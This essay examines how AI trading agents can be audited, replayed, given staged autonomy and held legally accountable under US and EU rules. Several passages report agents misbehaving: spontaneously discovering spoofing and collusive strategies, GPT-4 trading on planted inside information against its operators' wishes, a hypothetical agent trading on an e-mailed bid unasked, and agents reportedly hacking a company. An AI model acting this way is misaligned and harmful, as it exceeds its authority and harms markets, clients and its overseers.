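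It can take years to tell which of two good forecasters is better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a running confidence interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. The paper uses it to compare FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better, but it took about 10,000 games for this to become clear. An agent that makes ten forecasts each trading day would need about four years to make 10,000.

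### What an auditor would need

Scores show whether the agent is right often enough. After a large loss, someone also has to work out how one particular trade happened.

In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues ask whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from records alone. The records would need to include timestamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between the order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study they reviewed records all five, and the closest, which include Alpha Arena and FinAbstain, record three.

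One person did the classification, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call it provisional. They reviewed only published research, so a hedge fund may privately keep much better records. Still, most academic systems weren't built for audits. Many save the agent's reasoning, the least reliable of the five, but very few save approvals or the broker's own records.

The survey uses a made-up example of trading Nvidia shares to show what information can go missing. On day 1, a fake headline reports that analysts have upgraded Nvidia, and the agent saves a note that the outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. Only 800 shares of the second order are filled, so the broker shows 2,800 shares while the agent counts 3,000. If nobody recorded which notes the agent read before each order, a reviewer could find the fake headline and still not know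 which trades it caused.

It makes sense to review a few randomly chosen decisions each month, including profitable ones, because reviewing only after a loss would miss many problems. Ren and colleagues describe a study of attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. Leaving the whole review to software isn't yet realistic. On a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

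### Rerunning an old decision

If an agent's inputs are saved, a reviewer can run it again to check whether it makes the same decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents that handled made-up compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

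Ren and colleagues cited this study for the finding that small models give repeatable but often wrong answers. The current version no longer contains the accuracy figures behind that finding. It also leaves out a third task because that task's totals and labels were inconsistent, so the accuracy figures deserve little weight.

A newer experiment with better data supports the same point. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two AI programs that decided whether to allow actions in a simulated bank, giving each the same 108 situations three times. The more consistent program gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the other. But it matched the bank's written rules only 54.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the other, and in 46 situations it gave the same wrong verdict all three times.

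The paper also reran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on 100 made-up financial cases. About 95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 52% of Terra's and 45% of Sonnet's took the most common path, when paths had to match down to the exact inputs to each tool. (With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33%.) Some of the differences were only in wording, but others changed the information the agent had. In one case, two runs found a record of 50 similar past problems and the third, which worded its search differently, found nothing, though all three made the same decision.

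Records can agree perfectly even when the log is broken. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record of a case, and the records still matched. Comparing them with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught every deletion. For the Halden agent, the broker's trade confirmations can serve as the separate log for orders, and the software that fetches the news can keep its own list of what it delivered.

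None of these cases involved trading, so the percentages may not apply to it. They also depend on the number of reruns. An agent that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give that answer in all of three runs 73% of the time, but in all of eight runs only 43%. A customer who compares two models should rerun both the same number of times.

### Why model changes belong in the log

In January 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades with computer models. According to the SEC, the firm's staff had recognised weaknesses in some of the models by March 2019, but it didn't address them until August 2023. It also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to a $90 million penalty.

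Prosecutors charged the employee, Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering in September 2025. The law firm Foley reports that, according to the indictment, Wu changed the models again to hide the earlier changes after Two Sigma uncovered the scheme. A log of changes is therefore useful only if the people who make the changes can't edit it.

The earlier cases involved ordinary models and a human employee. An AI agent can change without anyone acting in bad faith, because the vendor may update its underlying model without telling the customer. Small changes in what the agent is shown can also affect its choices. DXRG's agents saw a list of the three coins that had risen most, and T.J. estimates that they picked the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed. The register should therefore save the exact text the model received, along with the prompt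 and software versions.

### How much freedom to give a biased expert

Economists have studied a similar decision since Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, which *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes as the usual starting point of the theory. In their version, a manager decides how much freedom to give someone who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't pay for good decisions, so she can only limit which choices that person is allowed to make.

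In the simplest version, the expert always wants to go too far by the same amount. Suppose the right position in Halden is somewhere between $0 and $2,000, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows the right amount but always prefers to buy $400 more. If the customer wants to minimise the average squared error, the best limit is

cap = highest sensible position − bias = $2,000 − $400 = $1,600

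The cap makes some positions too small, but it prevents more costly errors at the top.

| Arrangement | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Customer always buys $1,000, without the agent | $577 |
| Agent decides with no cap | $400 |
| Agent decides up to $1,600 | $343 |

The cap falls as the bias grows. At a bias of $1,000, the cap is $1,000, which is what she would buy without the agent, so she should give the agent no discretion.

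The agent's information matters just as much. If the agent can only narrow the right position to somewhere between $800 and $1,200, even a bias of $200 cancels the whole benefit of asking it. An agent whose forecasts are no better than chance can't narrow the range at all, so it should have no discretion, however well-behaved it is.

A simple cap isn't always best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that allowing every choice within a range is right when the manager's and the expert's preferences are close enough. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers the opposite extreme, an expert who wants the same thing whatever the facts are. This expert would always choose the end of the range, which would reveal nothing, so the manager does better to accept or reject its proposals. If the register shows that the agent buys the maximum every time, its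 choice of size contains no information, and the customer should set the size herself.

She won't know the agent's bias exactly. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that a manager who knows only the largest possible bias should set her rule for that bias. Suppose the agent's positions have averaged $400 larger than her own sizing formula would have set at the hit rate in the register. If that estimate has a standard error of $150, a cautious upper limit for the bias is $400 + 1.645 × $150, or about $650, which gives a cap of $1,350. With four times as much data, the standard error halves and the cap rises to about $1,480, so the agent gains discretion even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

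The theory fits trading agents only roughly. Holmström's expert knows the truth and exaggerates on purpose, whereas a language model may be overconfident even if it has no preferences. Part of its error is also random, and a cap doesn't make random errors informative. Some of the later results probably don't apply. For example, Ball and Gao (2024) show that banning a range of intermediate choices can push an expert to do more research, because staying uninformed becomes less attractive, but with software it is simpler to require the research.

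### From shadow trading to wider limits

The customer can widen the agent's discretion in stages, under conditions she writes down before the first stage. The numbers here are only examples for her $10,000 account.

| Stage | What the agent can do | When it moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow trading | Record the orders it would have sent | Betting score against the price reaches 20, simulated trades make money after realistic costs, and no entries are missing |
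| Small capital with approval | Trade up to $100 at a time, if she approves | After 50 orders, with real costs no higher than assumed and no order outside her instructions |
| Small capital without approval | Trade up to $100 at a time within a plan she approved | After another 100 forecasts, if the score betting against the agent is still below 20 |
| Wider limits | Trade up to $500, then more, never above the cap for its largest plausible bias | At each step, after another 100 forecasts on the same terms |

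Shadow trading comes first because it risks no money and reveals a lack of skill as well as any later stage would. It can't show whether the exchange will fill the orders or whether the protective stop will go through. The small-capital stages test this, but their profits are very weak evidence of skill. If the 60% forecast is right, a $100 trade like Halden's gains 60 cents on average. Over 50 such trades, a good agent would still lose money about one time in seven, while an agent with no skill would make money more than a third of the time.

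If the customer runs 20 agents in shadow mode and plans to promote the first to reach a score of 20, she should expect up to one false success, because each agent without skill has up to a 5% chance of reaching that score. Raising the threshold to 400 lowers the overall risk of a false success to at most 5%, but roughly doubles the number of forecasts a good agent needs.

Demotion should require less evidence than promotion, since sending a good agent back a stage means only some missed profit. The agent could drop one stage if the score from betting against its forecasts reaches 10, which happens to a well-calibrated agent at most 10% of the time, or if it has a drawdown of 10%. A drawdown is weak evidence about skill but a good reason to risk less while more forecasts come in. An order outside its instructions or a missing register entry should send the agent straight back to shadow trading,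 even if it made money.

A new model should also start again in shadow trading, because the old record describes a different forecaster. The new model may have learned the outcomes of old cases in training, so replaying them can't replace fresh forecasts. Replays are more useful for small changes, such as a reworded prompt. If the agent normally changes 5% of its decisions between reruns but changes 20% with the new prompt, the customer should treat it as a new agent.

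After a restart, reaching 150 forecasts takes about three and a half months at two independent forecasts per trading day, and the vendor may release another model before then. The customer can shorten the wait by keeping the old model for live trading, if the vendor still offers it, while the new one forecasts the same questions in shadow mode. If neither model stays available long enough to reach the threshold, the agent stays in shadow trading. That may frustrate the customer, but otherwise she would be risking money on an untested forecaster.

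## Who is legally responsible for an agent's trades

If the customer risks money on an untested forecaster, she will probably bear any loss herself, because her broker's terms treat the agent's decisions as hers. A firm that uses an agent to trade or advise clients can't pass on responsibility so easily. The law is least settled when an agent does something illegal that nobody asked it to do.

### When a firm runs the agent

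US securities law has no general exception for AI. The law firm Debevoise's guide *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. A broker that recommends Halden shares because its agent forecast a rise needs the same grounds as if an employee had made the forecast. Under Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule, the broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the shares are in the customer's best interest, given their cost, the customer's circumstances and the alternatives. Investment advisers owe their clients similar duties of care and loyalty. A firm that asks its agent for "this week's best stocks" and passes the answer on to clients would probably breach these duties, because the agent has no information about each client's circumstances, such as when they will need their savings.

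The firm also has to be honest about whether a person or an algorithm is choosing the trades. Debevoise cites the SEC's case against BlueCrest Capital, which failed to tell investors that an algorithm was managing much of their money and doing worse than the firm's human traders.

Other rules cover the orders themselves. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including when their customers use that access. In the EU, RTS 6 has applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include an AI agent that decides when to buy or how much.

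| Stage | US: Rule 15c3-5 | EU: RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software goes live | Written controls, which the broker reviews every year and its chief executive certifies | Tests away from the live market, approval by a designated person and a cautious launch |
| Before each order | Credit or capital limits, and blocks on orders with the wrong price or size or that look like duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
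| During trading | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, alerts within five seconds and a way to cancel all waiting orders |
| Who controls the limits | The broker, directly and exclusively, with a narrow exception for other brokers | The investment firm, even if it bought the software |

The SEC's first case under the market access rule ended in a $12 million fine for Knight Capital. A hedge fund that isn't a broker has to reach the exchange through one, so the broker's limits also apply to the fund's agent.

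RTS 6 makes a firm fully responsible for trading software it buys or outsources. A 2024 statement by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) on AI in retail investing similarly holds a firm's management responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore can't pass its regulatory responsibility to the vendor, although it might be able to sue the vendor for breach of contract.

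This standard is hard to meet for a firm that can't see inside the model or stop the vendor from changing it. RTS 6 requires testing before any substantial update, so if the vendor replaces the model, the firm would presumably have to retest its agent before letting it trade. But neither RTS 6 nor the market access rule sets any standard for how accurate the forecasts must be.

### Guidance for banks

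In 2011, US bank regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on checking financial models. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends testing a model before its first use, comparing its predictions with what happened, and having independent experts challenge it.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting share prices but not a language model that makes the same predictions, even though the language model is probably harder to check.

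The exclusion makes only a limited difference, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor controls lead to unsafe practices or violations of the law. SR 26-2 also calls for banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope, including agents.

KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to request information about generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, including agents and market activities (OCC, 2026). Its topics include human oversight, vendors, testing and audits.

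### Which FINRA statements create duties

In the *GenAI* section of its 2026 annual report, FINRA, the brokerage regulator, warns that an AI agent's decisions can be hard to trace when they involve many steps, and that general-purpose agents may lack the specialist knowledge they need. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, restrict what it can do and decide when a person should oversee it.

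These are suggestions, but FINRA's Rule 3110, which the same section mentions, requires every member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. In a dispute, a broker that had ignored all of the suggestions might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable. Ruppert's post on agents lists trade execution among the uses that firms are exploring, and includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

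FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

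A broker that followed the last suggestion literally wouldn't let its own agent trade at all. The advice seems to be about agents that firms use themselves, not those that customers connect. But it is odd to tell brokers to keep their own agents away from trading systems when they offer customers' agents access.

| Source | Does it create a duty? |
|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | Yes, for US brokers with market access |
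| RTS 6 | Yes, for EU investment firms that trade by algorithm |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes, for FINRA's member firms |
| Regulation Best Interest | Yes, for US brokers that make recommendations to retail customers |
| Suggestions in FINRA's annual reports and Ruppert's post | No |
| SR 26-2 | No, and it excludes agents |
| A broker's terms | Yes, by contract, between the broker and its customer |

### When a customer connects the agent

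Lawyers at Husch Blackwell examined Robinhood's terms in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The terms treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, even if she has allowed it to trade without asking her. She also accepts all risk for its trades and for anything an outside AI provider does with her data. The lawyers think this wording suggests she would be responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violations by the agent.

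A contract between Robinhood and a customer can settle which of them bears a loss, but it can't decide whom the SEC or a prosecutor charges. The Securities Exchange Act also voids any term that makes a customer waive the broker's duties under the Act. The customer might still have a claim if the broker's own controls failed, but probably not just because the agent's forecast was wrong.

Besides declining to supervise or audit customers' agents, brokers typically state that they don't recommend them. This matters because Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. In the brokers' view, a broker that lets Claude send orders is providing a connection rather than advice.

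That argument was stronger in May 2026, when Robinhood's customers had to bring their own agents. In the version announced in September, Robinhood supplies the agent and suggests instructions for it. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the SEC considers whether it would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security, and how closely it is tailored to that person. If Robinhood's own agent reviews a customer's holdings and proposes 40 shares of Halden, that looks a lot like a recommendation.

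The developer's legal position is no clearer. Debevoise explains that an investment adviser is someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A startup that sells a stock-picking agent fits this definition fairly well. It is less clear whether Anthropic does when a customer pays for Claude and uses it for both stock tips and recipes. A broker is someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others, which could include a company whose agent places the orders. LexBlog's lawyers expect the SEC to settle these questions case by case, perhaps after years of litigation.

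Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC on 23 June 2026, objecting that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible for an agent's trades (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They also objected that AI developers operate largely outside securities regulation even though their systems make important investment decisions. They warned that a model could favour certain companies because of biased training data, or trade without taking the customer's finances into account, and that markets could become more volatile if many agents react in the same way.

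The letter contains 13 questions, including whether the SEC formally approved any of these services, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces her broker's duties, and when a developer must register as a broker or adviser. The last is whether Congress needs to change the law.

The members also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The SEC withdrew that proposal in June 2025. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) describes one problem with the proposal, a definition so broad that it included Microsoft Excel. A narrower rule for software that can place trades would avoid this problem.

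The members asked for written answers by 31 July, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published any. The members belong to the minority party on the committee, so they can't compel a reply. The "SEC inquiry" mentioned in Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) refers to the lawmakers' questions to the SEC, not to an SEC investigation of brokers. In October, the SEC listed AI threats and brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest among its priorities for the next year's inspections (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). Inspections may reveal how brokers supervise agents, but they won't settle who counts as an adviser.

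### When nobody told the agent to break the law

Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy Halden as cheaply as possible. The agent places large sell orders, other traders see them and lower their prices, and the agent buys at the lower price and cancels its sell orders. This is spoofing, which the US government accused Navinder Sarao of after the 2010 flash crash. But nobody at the firm told the agent to spoof, or perhaps even knew that it could.

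Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) cites academic studies in which AI agents discovered manipulative and collusive strategies without human direction. The US ban on spoofing in futures markets applies only if the trader already meant to cancel the order when placing it. If an agent starts spoofing on its own to get a low price, it can't be a defendant, and the firm's staff wanted the low price but didn't intend to manipulate the market. In Davis Polk's series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the lawyer Joseph Hall argues that securities law depends on finding out which person decided what, and why.

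Lawyers writing on LexBlog note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but say it is unclear how those precedents apply to an agent that decides for itself when to place and cancel orders. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules cover AI but did not explain how to establish intent.

Regulators still have other ways to penalise a firm. The CFTC's general ban on manipulative schemes covers reckless conduct as well as intentional conduct. If the firm's surveillance staff noticed the cancelled orders and left the agent running, the firm would find it hard to claim it didn't know. A firm can also breach its duties to supervise trading and control market access without any bad intent, as when Knight Capital sent millions of orders by mistake. The SEC can bring some fraud charges for negligence. EU regulators can impose administrative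 penalties for orders that give a false signal about a share's price, even if they can't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

A firm is unlikely to escape all responsibility for its agent's trades, although it might avoid a charge of deliberate fraud and the heavier penalties that come with it. A private customer is more likely to escape responsibility, because they have no legal duty to run a surveillance department. Criminal charges would be even harder to prove, since most crimes require a guilty state of mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* leaves open whether prosecutors can or should charge the person behind a misbehaving agent.

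Insider trading raises a similar problem. US law prohibits company insiders from trading on important information that isn't public. Manabat explains that the law also covers outsiders who misuse such information in breach of a duty to its source, such as the law-firm partner in a 1997 Supreme Court case who traded on a planned takeover bid by his firm's client.

Suppose the customer is a lawyer working on the $60 bid for Halden, and she has connected her agent to her work e-mail and her brokerage account. The agent reads about the bid and buys Halden at $50 without telling her. Under an SEC rule, a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the person making it was aware of it. She knew about the bid, so the SEC could argue that the rule covers her even though she didn't know about the trade. If she hadn't opened the e-mail, only the agent would have had the information, and it's much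 less clear whether anyone would have broken the law.

The same SEC rule offers a defence for trades made under a plan that someone adopted in good faith before learning the inside information. The plan can use a written formula or a computer program to set the amount, price and date. This defence suits a fixed rule much better than an agent that can read new e-mails and change its trades in response, so giving an agent more discretion can also increase its owner's legal risk.

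As of May 2026, Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI system had traded on inside information against its operators' wishes. In the experiment where GPT-4 did so, the researchers had planted the tip and knew which trade to examine, whereas a real supervisor would have to find the tip among thousands of messages.

An agent could also steal the information it trades on. In a case that began in 2007, a hacker named Dorozhko traded on a company's unpublished results. A trial court found no insider trading because he owed nobody a duty of trust, but an appeals court revived the SEC's case in 2009. The appeals court still assumed a human hacker. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, and asks what could replace intent if no person is behind a financial crime.

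Hall wants Congress to act soon, rather than leave the SEC to work out the law through trial-and-error enforcement as it did with crypto. Making owners liable for everything their agents do would be simple, but it would also punish owners for crimes they couldn't have foreseen. Requiring proof of intent would let owners escape liability by blaming their agents. A sensible compromise would be to hold owners liable when they ignore warnings or give an agent access it obviously shouldn't have. The lawyer in the example could have avoided the problem by keeping her trading agent out of her work e-mail.
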